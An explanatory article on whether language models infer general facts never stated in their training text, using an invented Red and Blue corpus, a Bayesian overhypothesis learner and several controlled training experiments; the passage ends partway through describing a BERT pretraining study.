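# How language models infer unstated general facts from their training data

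## What does it mean for a language model to infer a fact it was never told?

A language model is a computer program that learns from text to predict text. Its training text consists largely of particular statements, such as that a certain person was born in a certain town or that a certain bridge opened in a certain year. After training, a model sometimes behaves as if it had also learned a high-level fact, meaning a general fact that holds across many training examples but is stated in none of them. One example is that people stay people whatever else happens to them.

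It is hard to show that a model has inferred a fact it was never told, because a model that had only memorized its training text would give many of the same answers. Their answers would differ only on cases the training text doesn't cover.

### How a model learns from text

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In its example, a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and lower probabilities to other words. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units, computes these probabilities, and numbers called weights determine what each unit does. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. The model keeps everything it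 retains from training in these weights and has no separate store of sentences to consult.

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in real documents from a very large body of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The loss measures the error, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.44 gives a loss of about 0.82, and a probability close to 1 gives a loss close to 0.

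Gradient descent is the method for choosing each change to the weights. Course slides from Wellesley College compare it to getting to the bottom of a river canyon by repeatedly looking around for the steepest way down and going that way. The position in the canyon stands for the current weights, and the height stands for the loss. For simple models, the landscape has a single low point, and gradient descent always reaches it. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks, so two training runs can end with different weights.

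Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on chosen data, done after pretraining. It changes the weights through the same kind of small corrections as pretraining. Most experiments on large models use fine-tuning because pretraining a new model for each experiment would cost too much. In-context learning changes no weights. A user puts a few examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever the model picks up this way is gone when the conversation ends.

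Gradient descent favours any change to the weights that improves the prediction of the next token. Storing a sentence can do this as well as learning a rule can, so the procedure doesn't require a model to learn general facts. The textbook gives reason to think that models still learn more than sentences. When a sentence lists roses, dahlias and peonies and then continues with "flowers", a model that learns to predict the last word can also learn that all three are kinds of flower. That sentence comes close to stating the fact, though, whereas a high-level fact has to be inferred from many sentences.

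### The Red and Blue corpus

Suppose someone writes a corpus about a few thousand invented people, each of whom is either Red or Blue. Each person appears in several documents. For example, Anna Weld is Red in a notice about her bakery, in a report of a court case ten years later, and in her obituary. People in the corpus move house, marry and change jobs, but nobody's colour ever changes. The writer never states that colours are permanent.

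This example is an illustration, not a published experiment. It isolates the question of whether a model trained on the corpus learns only the colours of a few thousand people, or also learns that a person keeps one colour for life. That second fact is a generalisation about generalisations, called an overhypothesis.

Ordinary text also leaves general facts unstated. The subject of a biography may go from poverty to wealth, or change country or religion, but she stays human throughout, and biographers don't mention it. A million biographies therefore give a model a million examples of people staying human, but perhaps no sentence saying that they do. The advantage of the invented corpus is that a model trained only on it can't have learned the rule from a statement elsewhere.

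### Four results of the same training

Training on the Red and Blue corpus could leave a model in any of four conditions, and a different question would reveal each.

| Result | What the model does | A question that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | Repeats stored sentences | Give the opening words of the bakery notice. Does the model finish it? |
| Rewording | Gives a trained person's colour under wording that the corpus lacks | "To which of the two groups did the baker Anna Weld belong?" |
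| Extension | Expects a new person, met once, to keep their colour | "Tomas Lind was Blue when he left school. He is sixty now, and he is …" |
| Statement | Gives the rule in words | "Can a Red person ever become Blue?" |

Here, the model "expects" "Blue" if it assigns a much higher probability to "Blue" than to "Red" as the next word. Only extension and statement count as inferring the high-level fact. A list of names and their colours would be enough for recitation and rewording, because both concern people whose colours were given in the corpus.

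A language model can recite a fact from its training data and still fail to give it in answer to a question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a six-sentence biography (birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer, place of work) and trained small models on these texts from scratch. Given the text of a biography up to a fact, the models predicted the fact's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the same questions about the other half. The models answered 9.7% correctly. When the training data contained five biographies of each person instead of one, in different words and with the sentences shuffled, the models answered 96.6% correctly.

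This failure happened because a model can learn to reproduce a sentence without learning the fact it states. In the single biographies, the facts always came in the same order, so a model could predict the employer from the preceding text without tying the employer to the person. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with a probe, a small classifier trained to identify a fact from the network's internal state. Until the word just before the employer's name, the probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When the model had been trained on the five shuffled versions, the probe almost always succeeded, even before the text had given any of the six facts.

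More recent work supports the distinction. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated statement of a fact with training on varied examples of it. Models trained on the repeated statement were less accurate on questions that required them to apply the fact, combine it with another or reason from a changed version of it, though their answers were often roughly right. But varied wording does not always help. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for research on memorisation, includes two that were trained on paraphrased biographies and paraphrased questions from a multiple-choice exam. Researchers could still extract personal details from these two models, though less reliably than from a model trained on the original biographies. On the original exam questions, these two models scored no better than chance.

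So a test of what the model learned about Anna Weld should use wording that doesn't appear in the corpus, and the corpus should describe her in more than one way. Even a perfect score would show only that the model had learned the right colour for each name in the corpus, not that it had inferred the high-level fact.

Extension is the better test, but a model can pass it by copying. Language models readily repeat words from the prompt, so a model might continue the sentence about Tomas Lind with "Blue" merely because the prompt contains that word. One control is to ask the same kind of question about something that does change in the corpus, such as where people live. Suppose the prompt says that Lind lived in the town of Carrow when he left school. If the model places him there at sixty just as confidently as it calls him Blue, it is copying. If it is confident about the colour but not the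 town, it has learned that colours last and homes change, which the training documents show but never state. A second check is to train a twin model on a corpus in which colours do change, and see whether it is less confident than the first that Lind is still Blue.

Statement would be the most convincing of the four for a model trained only on the corpus. But a large commercial model has already been trained on text about blood groups, eye colours and castes before anyone fine-tunes it on Reds and Blues, so it may answer that colours are permanent because that is a fair guess about labels in general. Researchers therefore need to ask the model the same question before fine-tuning as well. Extension and statement also need not appear together. A model could predict every new person's colour correctly and still give a muddled answer about the rule, much as a fluent speaker can follow a rule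 of grammar without being able to state it.

### Out-of-context reasoning

Researchers call much of this kind of inference out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a short primer, defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, which is the text available to the model as it answers. The model answers without writing out intermediate steps.

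His opening example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers Camilo José Cela has presumably combined two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won in 1989. The Red and Blue corpus could support the same kind of deduction. If one document lists Anna Weld as Red and another mentions that Reds vote on Tuesdays, a model can work out when she votes. Models can fail at even such short deductions. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes tests in which models saw relations such as a < b and b < c only in training and then had to judge whether a < c. The models mostly did better than chance but were not consistent.

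The conclusion that colours are permanent is instead an induction, because it goes beyond the evidence. No number of documents in which Anna Weld is Red entails that she will be Red in the next one, let alone that Tomas Lind will stay Blue. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi, Betley and colleagues, 2024) calls this form of inference inductive out-of-context reasoning. In the paper's best-known case, a model fine-tuned only on distances between an unnamed city and other places identified the city as Paris. The paper defines the task as inductive because the model has to pool evidence from many training samples, and as out-of-context because the model sees that evidence only during training. The hidden fact or value that explains the samples is called the latent. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) defines inductive out-of-context reasoning more briefly, as inferring common patterns from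 observations in the training data.

Researchers define out-of-context reasoning differently, which matters when comparing results. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) attributes a looser definition to Berglund and colleagues (2023), under which recalling a specific training fact that is absent from the prompt is enough to count. Rewording a training fact would therefore count under that definition, but under Evans's it would count only if the question also required some reasoning. Evans's definition is more useful here.

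With in-context learning, the evidence for a pattern is in the prompt rather than the training data. If a prompt lists forty people who each kept their colour and the model then predicts that a forty-first will keep theirs, it got the pattern from the prompt. The question about Tomas Lind is a mixed case, because the prompt gives his colour but any grounds for thinking he will keep it must come from the weights. To stop the prompt from supplying even his colour, one could put Lind's single appearance in an extra training document and then ask about him with nothing but the question in the prompt.

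Researchers usually use "emergent abilities" to mean skills that larger models show and small ones lack. Inferring a high-level fact is a different idea, because it concerns how one model's conclusions relate to its training data rather than how models of different sizes compare. It could in principle occur in a very small network, though size may well affect how often it happens.

Evans concedes that "often we do not know for sure" whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it. He therefore chooses questions whose answers are very unlikely to appear in the training text, such as the one about Swift and the Nobel Prize. Experimenters can only judge how likely an answer is to appear in the training text of a model pretrained on much of the web, but they can check whether it appears in a corpus they invented.

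In the primer, Evans assumes that the model reasons about Swift and Cela inside the network as it produces its answer, without writing the steps down. In an earlier talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) described a second route, in which training combines the separate facts so that the model later has to retrieve only one. He thought it very unlikely that a model could recall a hundred premises one after another without writing anything down. A model would have to infer the permanence of colours from thousands of people, so if it has that fact at all, the second route is much more plausible.

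The 2026 primer uses compression to explain how, in some inductive cases, part of the reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model learns a more compact way to represent the data. In the Red and Blue case, a thousand people with five documents each make 5,000 colours to predict. A learner that treats every mention separately has to be told all 5,000, but one that has learned that a person's colour stays the same needs only the first mention of each person, 1,000 in all, to predict the other 4,000.

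## What would an ideal learner conclude from the same examples?

An ideal learner starts from stated assumptions, has unlimited memory and computing time, and revises its beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require. Working out what it would conclude from the Red and Blue corpus can show how far the corpus justifies believing that colours are permanent, given those assumptions. No network learns this way, but researchers can compare a network's conclusions with the ideal learner's.

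### Goodman's bags of marbles

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the inference in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws one black marble from a new bag. That marble alone would reveal little about the rest of the bag, but the earlier bags give her good reason to think that the rest are black too. Her reason is an overhypothesis, that every bag in the stack holds marbles of one colour. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, extend the term to any abstract knowledge that determines which narrower hypotheses a learner considers. Here the learner considers "all black", "all white" and "all green", but no mixtures.

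In the Red and Blue corpus, each person corresponds to a bag, and each document that gives the person's colour corresponds to a marble drawn from that bag.

The earlier bags also fit a second overhypothesis, that every bag is either all black or all white. Drawing a green marble from a new bag would distinguish the two, because a learner who holds the first would expect more green marbles, while a learner who holds the second would have no basis for predicting the next marble. The Red and Blue corpus has the same ambiguity, and an experimenter could test for it by introducing a newcomer who is Green.

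People reason in this way. In a 1983 experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, described by Kemp and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unknown island tribe, the Barratos. They concluded that most Barratos were brown, but gave a much lower estimate of how many were obese. Many explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight. Jiang and Lucas (2022), in *Actively learning to learn causal relationships*, found that people also carry overhypotheses about cause and effect from one task to the next.

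### A model that learns how uniform the bags are

Kemp and colleagues expressed this reasoning as a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which a learner holds beliefs at several levels of abstraction and revises them together. The lower level contains beliefs about the mix of colours in each bag, and the level above contains beliefs about the whole stack, described by two quantities, β and α. β is the average colour mix across the stack, and α, the concentration parameter, measures how much the colours vary within a bag. When α is small, the learner expects each bag to be nearly uniform (or, in the Red and Blue case, each individual to keep one type), and when α is large, the learner expects every bag to have about the same mix as the stack.

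The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of α, and revises it as it sees more marbles. Learning that α is small amounts to learning the overhypothesis.

If Red and Blue are equally common overall, the model gives a simple rule for prediction. After r Red labels among n labels for one person, the probability that the next label is Red is

(α/2 + r) / (α + n).

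The learner predicts as if it had seen α imaginary labels for each person before the first real one, half of them Red and half Blue. With α = 10, there are five imaginary labels of each colour, so a few real labels barely shift the prediction. With α = 0.1, there is only a twentieth of an imaginary label of each colour, so the first real label almost completely determines the prediction.

Kemp and colleagues compared this learner with one that cannot revise α and β. Both observed 20 tribes, ten all brown-skinned and ten all white-skinned, and then one brown-skinned member of a new tribe. The learner that could revise α and β estimated the share of brown-skinned people in the new tribe at 0.99. The restricted learner estimated it at 0.75, because with α and β fixed, the earlier tribes could not affect its estimate for a new one.

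### Ten people from the Red and Blue corpus

Kemp and colleagues allow every positive value of α, but the calculation can be done by hand if the learner considers only two values and starts with even odds between them. When α = 0.1, people nearly always keep one colour, and when α = 10, a person's colour varies almost freely from one document to the next. Suppose Anna Weld appears in four documents and is Red in all of them. The table gives the probability of each label in turn, with a fair coin for comparison.

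| | α = 0.1 | α = 10 | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First label is Red | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Second is Red | 0.955 | 0.545 | 0.500 |
| Third is Red | 0.976 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| Fourth is Red | 0.984 | 0.615 | 0.500 |
| All four are Red | 0.458 | 0.098 | 0.063 |
| Cost of the record in bits | 1.13 | 3.35 | 4.00 |

Anna's record is 4.68 times as probable under α = 0.1 as under α = 10. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies its odds by that ratio, so it now favours α = 0.1 by 4.68 to 1. One person is weak evidence, but each further person with a constant record, whether Red or Blue, multiplies the odds by 4.68 again. After ten such people, the odds are about 5 million to 1.

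The result changes what the learner expects of a new person. The learner has seen Tomas Lind once, as Red. Before seeing the ten people, it would have given equal weight to the two values of α, and the probability that Lind is Red next time would have been 0.75, the average of 0.955 and 0.545. After the ten people, it is 0.95. The whole difference comes from documents about other people, and the extension test checks whether a network behaves this way.

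Now suppose that one of the ten was Red twice and Blue twice. That record is evidence against permanence, since it is 13.6 times as probable under α = 10 as under α = 0.1. But the records of all ten people together still favour α = 0.1 by about 79,000 to 1, so the rule still holds as a strong tendency. The odds would favour α = 10 only if at least four of the ten had such mixed records. A learner that had considered only strict permanence would have to reject the rule at the first mixed record, because strict permanence gives that record a probability of zero.

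The ideal learner infers the general fact from repeated observations of many individuals, so the arrangement of the data matters as well as the amount. The first label has a probability of 0.5 under every value of α, so a corpus that mentioned a million people once each would provide no evidence about whether colours last. Kemp and colleagues illustrate the effect of arrangement with 64 marbles drawn from bags that each hold one colour. Drawing one marble from each of 64 bags does not change the learner's beliefs about α. Drawing 32 from each of two bags teaches it a lot about those bags but little about bags in general. The best arrangement in their simulations was two marbles from each of 32 bags. The optimum depends on the range of α considered. If α could only lie between 0.1 and 10, five or six labels per person would be the most informative use of a fixed total.

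An ideal learner can be more certain of the general fact than of any particular one. In another of their simulations, the learner saw two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs were mixed. It became fairly certain how mixed the bags are in general but remained unsure what any single bag contained.

### The same result as compression

The bottom row of the table restates the probabilities as code lengths. Under an ideal code, recording an event with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is called the event's surprisal. A fair coin flip takes one bit, and more likely events take less. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a compression method called arithmetic coding, a model's probabilities can determine the length of the compressed text. The training loss of a language model is the same quantity with a different base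 of logarithm, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces this connection to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on coding and Jorma Rissanen's 1978 principle of minimum description length, which treats learning as the search for the shortest description of the data.

A record of four identical labels takes 1.13 bits to encode under α = 0.1, 3.35 bits under α = 10 and 4 bits under fair coin flips. The first label takes one bit in every case, so the other three together take only about an eighth of a bit under α = 0.1. Over ten people with such records, α = 0.1 saves 22.3 bits compared with α = 10, which is equivalent to odds of 2 to the power of 22.3, or about 5 million, to one in its favor.

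A full description of the data must also include the rule. The rule has to be stated only once, however many people it covers, so a rule that would lengthen the description of one biography can shorten the description of a thousand.

### Why a network may still miss the rule

Training a learner to predict well favours finding the rule. A learner that expects colours to stay the same has a loss of about 0.07 bits on the second mention of a new person, compared with 1 bit for a learner that guesses. Its loss is lower by this amount for every new person, including people who appear in no training document.

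But gradient descent doesn't require the rule, because a stored list of names and colours predicts the training documents just as well. Language models usually have plenty of room for such a list. Morris and colleagues trained transformers, the standard type of network for language models, on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. At that rate, the colours of a thousand people would take up the capacity of fewer than 300 parameters, not counting the capacity needed to tell the names apart, and even the smallest language models have many times that number.

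Storing examples can also lower the training loss further than any rule could. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, built an artificial language in which this effect is measurable. It has 60 words in six groups of ten, and every sentence uses one word from each group. Five of the groups come in a fixed order, and the sixth comes either first or last. A learner that knows only this grammar needs 20.93 bits per sentence, the base-2 logarithm of the two million equally likely sentences, while uniform guessing among the 60 words needs 35.44. A model that needs fewer than 20.93 bits per sentence on its training data must have stored something about those particular sentences.

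Wang and colleagues trained three transformers of different sizes for a million steps. The smallest model's loss stayed close to the grammar's figure, both on its training sentences and on word combinations held out of training. The largest model's loss ended well below that figure on its training sentences but rose far above it on the held-out combinations. It had become better at predicting its training data but worse at applying the rule. This agrees with a mathematical result in *Know Your Limits* (2025) that a model generalises worse when it is trained past the entropy of its dataset, which is the uncertainty that no pattern in the data can remove.

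The variety of the training data can also determine whether storing is worthwhile. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports experiments with sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. When the training set contained only a few chains, the network's loss settled at the level of the best possible predictor that memorises those chains. A network learning about ten people is in a similar position, because a list of ten colours is easy to store.

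Simplicity also depends on how one measures it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models a transformer's choice between a memorising and a generalising solution as a Bayesian comparison that weighs each solution's loss against its complexity. For some regression tasks, the comparison failed to predict the transformers' bias towards memorising when there were few distinct tasks. It measured complexity by the compressed size of the computer code for each solution, and the two programs were about equally long. "A person's colour never changes" is short in English, but that doesn't make it easy for gradient descent to encode in a network's weights. An ideal learner and a transformer can draw very different conclusions from the same data. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, reports that Kemp's ideal learner inferred an α of 0.005 from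 artificial corpora on which small transformers stayed at chance for new nouns.

### The order of the evidence

The order in which the ideal learner reads the documents doesn't affect its conclusion. Its final odds are its starting odds multiplied by one ratio per person, and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. If the person with the mixed record comes first, the odds after that person are 13.6 to 1 against the rule, and nine constant people then raise them to 79,000 to 1 in its favour. If that person comes last, the odds climb to about a million to 1 in favour and then fall to 79,000 to 1. A learner that stopped halfway would hold different beliefs in the two cases.

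The order of the labels within one person's record also doesn't affect the record's probability. Under α = 0.1, the sequences Red, Red, Blue, Blue and Red, Blue, Red, Blue both have probability 0.00385. The denominators in the formula are α, α + 1, α + 2 and α + 3 whichever colours appear, and the numerators are the same four numbers in a different order.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that in classical information theory, observing X and then Y provides as much information as observing Y and then X. This is true both in Shannon's theory and in the theory built on Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs the data). Both theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues argue that for an observer with limited power, order can change how much there is to learn. One of their examples is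 that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although this concerns the order of words within a text rather than the order of documents.

Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to be order-independent either. Each update depends on the current weights, so swapping two documents can change the final weights. If two networks train on the same documents in different orders and make different predictions about Tomas Lind, at least one of them differs from the ideal learner, because the order of training is not evidence about colours.

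The dates inside the documents, by contrast, are evidence. The marble model ignores them because it treats a person's labels as independent draws from a bag. It therefore cannot distinguish someone who changes permanently from Red to Blue from someone who switches back and forth. After two labels of each colour, it gives both people an even chance of being Red next. A learner could discover that people change at most once only if its initial hypotheses included that possibility.

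### When the sample hides the exceptions

Every learner, even an ideal one, depends on such prior assumptions. Kemp (2008), in *The acquisition of inductive constraints*, illustrates this with Goodman's example of emeralds. The green emeralds examined so far fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before 2050 and blue otherwise. Similarly, the Red and Blue corpus fits both the rule that everyone keeps their colour permanently and the rule that everyone keeps it until 2050 and then swaps. Both rules give the existing documents the same probability, so those documents can't shift the odds between them, and the learner's preference for the first comes entirely from its prior. Kemp also cites the No Free Lunch theorem from machine learning, according to which no learning method beats random guessing on average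 across all conceivable situations.

The calculation above assumes that people who change colour are just as likely to appear in the corpus as people who don't. Suppose instead that one person in five in the invented world changes colour, and the writer leaves all of them out. The learner sees only constant records and still multiplies its odds by 4.68 for each one. After ten people, it puts the odds that colour is permanent at 5 million to 1, even though colour is not permanent in that world. More data of the same kind makes the error worse, and after twenty people the odds would be about 26 trillion to 1.

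The learner's arithmetic is correct, but it would calculate differently if it knew how the writer had chosen the people. Given that only constant records can enter the corpus, Anna Weld's must be either four Reds or four Blues, and each has a probability of one half under both α = 0.1 and α = 10. The ratio is then 1 instead of 4.68, and the odds stay even however many people the learner reads about. All of the apparent evidence came from the learner's assumption that people whose records change would also have appeared in the corpus.

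A learner that reads about the lives of many dogs, horses and elephants, but nothing about insects, has good grounds to infer that an animal keeps one bodily form from infancy to death. That inference is wrong for caterpillars. Kemp and colleagues extended their model in a way that could in principle prevent this error. The extended learner groups categories into broader kinds and infers a separate α for each, so it can learn that one kind of animal keeps its form and another doesn't. But it has to discover the kinds from data, and its prior favours having few of them. With the setting they used, if the learner has placed ten species in a single kind, it gives an eleventh about a 5% probability of belonging to a new kind before seeing any of its features. It will therefore probably expect the first caterpillar it meets to remain a caterpillar. More books about horses wouldn't lead it to form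 a second kind, but a few life histories of butterflies and beetles could.

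## Does training on text produce general facts or only stored examples?

The published experiment closest to the Red and Blue corpus had a negative result. In a single-author preprint, Cacioli trained small transformers on sentences about invented categories of objects, such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." The three words before "thing" name a shape, a colour and a texture. Every blicket has the mundi shape, while colour and texture vary from one blicket to the next. The main corpus has 32 such categories, each with its own noun and 12 to 16 examples. The sentences support the general fact that things with the same name have the same shape, but none of them states it. Children learn this early. In a 2002 study that Cacioli cites, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning names for objects grouped by shape, and afterwards grouped unfamiliar objects by shape too.

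Cacioli registered his hypotheses and analysis in advance and trained 120 models, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, on eight versions of the corpus. Each test question offered two completions, and the model's answer was the one it gave the higher probability. The models chose the right shape over a wrong one every time for nouns they had been trained on, but were right 50–52% of the time for new nouns, about the 50% expected from guessing. Models trained on the main corpus did no better on new nouns than models trained on a scrambled version, in which the constant feature differed from category to category.

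### A question that no learner could answer

The score on new nouns is weak evidence because the models had no way to work out the answer. Cacioli assigned each new noun a shape, but the noun never appeared in training and the prompt gave no example of it. Knowing that all zulls share a shape doesn't help anyone guess which shape it is. An ideal learner would also score 50%, just as it gives a person's first colour label a probability of 0.5 whatever it believes about permanence. More training text and a larger model didn't raise the score, which Cacioli counts as support for his conclusion, but neither could have raised it.

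He also ran a fairer test, where the prompt first gives an example: "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing." A learner that had inferred the general fact would now expect the next zull to have the sallo shape. The ideal learner, with the α of 0.005 mentioned above, would give "sallo" a probability of over 99% if the ten shapes were equally common. The transformers improved only a little, with the mean rank of the correct shape word going from 5.65 to 4.28 (a mean of 1 would mean it was always the most probable). The rank improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. Cacioli concludes that the example made its words more probable in that kind of sentence but taught the models nothing about zulls in particular.

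The comparison with a different noun is flawed because the network represented all the new nouns almost identically. Cacioli measured an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between their activation patterns, where 1 means that two patterns point in the same direction, compared with 0.728 for trained nouns. The new nouns were so similar because training had never adjusted their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the network's input. When Cacioli gave them the embeddings of trained nouns, the similarity fell to 0.735. A model that cannot distinguish two new nouns would improve equally on both, even if it had learned the general fact. But if it had learned the fact, it should have improved a great deal on both, because it would treat either question as being about zulls. A mean rank above 4 is therefore still evidence that these models had not learned to carry a shape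 over from one mention of a noun to the next.

The experiment does not show whether the models would do better if each new noun had appeared in one training sentence, which would have trained its embedding. As suggested above, the same change would keep Tomas Lind's colour out of the prompt.

Cacioli's models relied heavily on sentence templates rather than on the nouns themselves. In one version of the corpus, some categories had a constant shape and others a constant texture, and the template indicated which group a noun belonged to. For the texture group, the models chose the right word 98–100% of the time when the question included the template, but only 14–24% of the time when it gave the noun alone. Guessing would score about 50%, so without the template the models favored the wrong word, perhaps because they defaulted to shape.

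Even for trained nouns, recall was perfect only when the model chose between two options. When Cacioli looked at the single most probable next word instead, the model trained from one of the five random seeds gave the correct shape for 66% of the trained nouns. The other four models never gave the correct shape, though they produced some shape word about 65% of the time. The network still encoded the correct shape, since a probe could read it from the internal state with 99.2% accuracy.

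The ideal learner served as a check that the corpora contained the intended regularity. It inferred a far higher α for the scrambled corpus (0.78) than for the main corpus, so the main corpus did provide evidence for the general fact. This rules out a faulty corpus as the explanation for the result, but not a badly posed question, because α describes what the learner inferred about categories, not how well it would answer the questions given to the transformers.

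### Fathers, sons and new people

Models trained on much more text about invented people did apply a general rule to new people. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on sentences about family and friendship. The training text gives each relation in both directions, with one sentence stating that A is the father of B and another that B is the son of A. No sentence states that the two always go together. The same group published a shorter account without peer review, *A Controlled Study for Memorization and Emergence of Relational Semantics in LLMs*, in the proceedings of a Japanese conference in March 2026.

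One of the tests covers people whose relationship the training text gives in only one direction. If the text gives A as the father of B, the model has to answer who the son of A is. Another test uses people who appear nowhere in training. The prompt gives the fact and begins its converse, as in "A is the father of B. B is the son of", and the model has to supply A.

With 2,000 family groups in the training text, each described by seven facts, 12-layer models filled in a missing fact about familiar people more than 95% of the time, but almost never did so for new people. They may have managed the familiar cases just by associating the two names. Above 2,000 groups, accuracy on new people rose abruptly and eventually passed 95%. When the model had to answer a question instead of completing a sentence, accuracy on new people began to rise only above 20,000 groups and reached about 85%.

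More data had the opposite effect on the first test, where accuracy fell below 5% at 200,000 groups. Zhu and colleagues attribute the fall to limited capacity, because a model of fixed size had to store more names as the data grew, and deeper models did better. With that many groups, the models could apply the pattern to new people but had lost most of the facts about the old ones. A small network could learn the pattern. Accuracy on new people was about 85% with two layers, compared with about 10% with one.

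The number of wordings also affected accuracy on new people. Zhu and colleagues kept 10,000 family groups and varied how many differently worded paragraphs described each one. The table shows the results.

| Paragraphs per group | Inverse relations (father and son) | Symmetric relations (friends) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 97.0% |

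This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because ten paragraphs per group contain ten times as much text as one. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

A more serious doubt is whether the models learned anything about fathers. In this training text, every relation between two people can be reversed, either into its inverse or into itself. The correct completion is therefore always the other person's name, and a model could score 100% while ignoring the words "father" and "son". Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that "shallow matching" could solve some of the prompts. A relation that doesn't reverse would be a useful control, like the towns in the Red and Blue corpus. Given "A admires B. B admires", a model that had only learned to name the other person would answer A with high confidence, but it should have low confidence in any answer if it had learned what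 the words imply.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a rule involving three people, that the father of someone's father is that person's grandfather. Accuracy on new people was close to zero with 50,000 groups and 47.6% with 100,000. The higher figure may not show that the model partly learned the rule. If the prompt names the grandfather and asks for the grandchild, a model that picks at random between the other two people would be right about half the time.

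Word order also affected what the models learned. When every training sentence about two people, A and B, put A first, the models did far worse on questions that mentioned B and asked for A. The gap was about as large for friends as for fathers and sons. Because friendship is mutual, Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to left-to-right prediction rather than a failure to learn the relation. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders.

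### How variety weakens a shortcut

Cacioli's corpus used five templates for sentences containing a noun, and he suggests that so little variety may have encouraged the models to rely on templates. He cites *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025), which shows mathematically when training a very simple transformer produces a shortcut and when it produces a general mechanism.

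In one task, a sequence contains the same trigger word twice, with filler words around it. After the second trigger, the network has to repeat the word that followed the first. It can do this by searching for the earlier trigger and copying the next word, a mechanism called an induction head. But the training sequences always have as many filler words before the first trigger as between the two, so position alone also gives the answer. If the second trigger is the ninth word, the word to copy is always the fifth. Both methods are perfect on the training data, but only the induction head works when the two numbers of filler words differ.

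Gradient descent strengthens both methods at once. Each gap length strengthens its own positional link, such as from the ninth word to the fifth or from the eleventh to the sixth, whereas sequences of every length strengthen the same induction head. More varied gaps therefore split the positional signal into weaker pieces and leave the general one intact. Kawata and colleagues measure the balance with a quantity they call the max-sum ratio. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, the ratio is

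R = max[q(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ[q(ℓ)/ℓ].

R is 1 if every sequence has the same gap, and about 0.27 if gaps of 3 to 8 words are equally common. The theorem gives two thresholds for R. Below the lower one, the network copies correctly regardless of the gaps, and above the upper one, it fails on some sequences with unequal gaps. Both thresholds shrink in inverse proportion to the number of different trigger words, because the induction signal is divided among the triggers.

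The proof covers a single layer trained with one large step for each of its two weight matrices, and the input already encodes which word precedes each word. When Kawata and colleagues trained three-layer transformers in the usual way, more varied gaps again favoured the general mechanism, but the transition was less sharp.

The Red and Blue corpus could contain a similar shortcut. If every document gave a person's colour as its fifth word and again as its last, a model could predict the last word by copying the fifth, without connecting the colour to the person. Documents of different lengths and layouts would make that copying less reliable. But the theorem is about copying within one sequence. Nobody has proved that variety has the same effect on a regularity spread over thousands of separate documents, though the figures for new people in the table above are compatible with that effect.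 Cacioli acknowledges that models trained on more varied sentences might not fail.

### Birds, robins and airplanes

Ordinary text is far more varied than any of these corpora, but an experimenter has much less control over it. In *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2022) pretrained BERT, an early transformer that learns by filling in hidden words, for a million steps on Wikipedia and books. Every 50,000 steps, they inserted 20 premises such as "robins are birds" into the training text, trained the model for one more step, and measured whether "fly" had become more probable in "robins can ___". As a control, they also measured the probability of a wrong completion, such as "swim".

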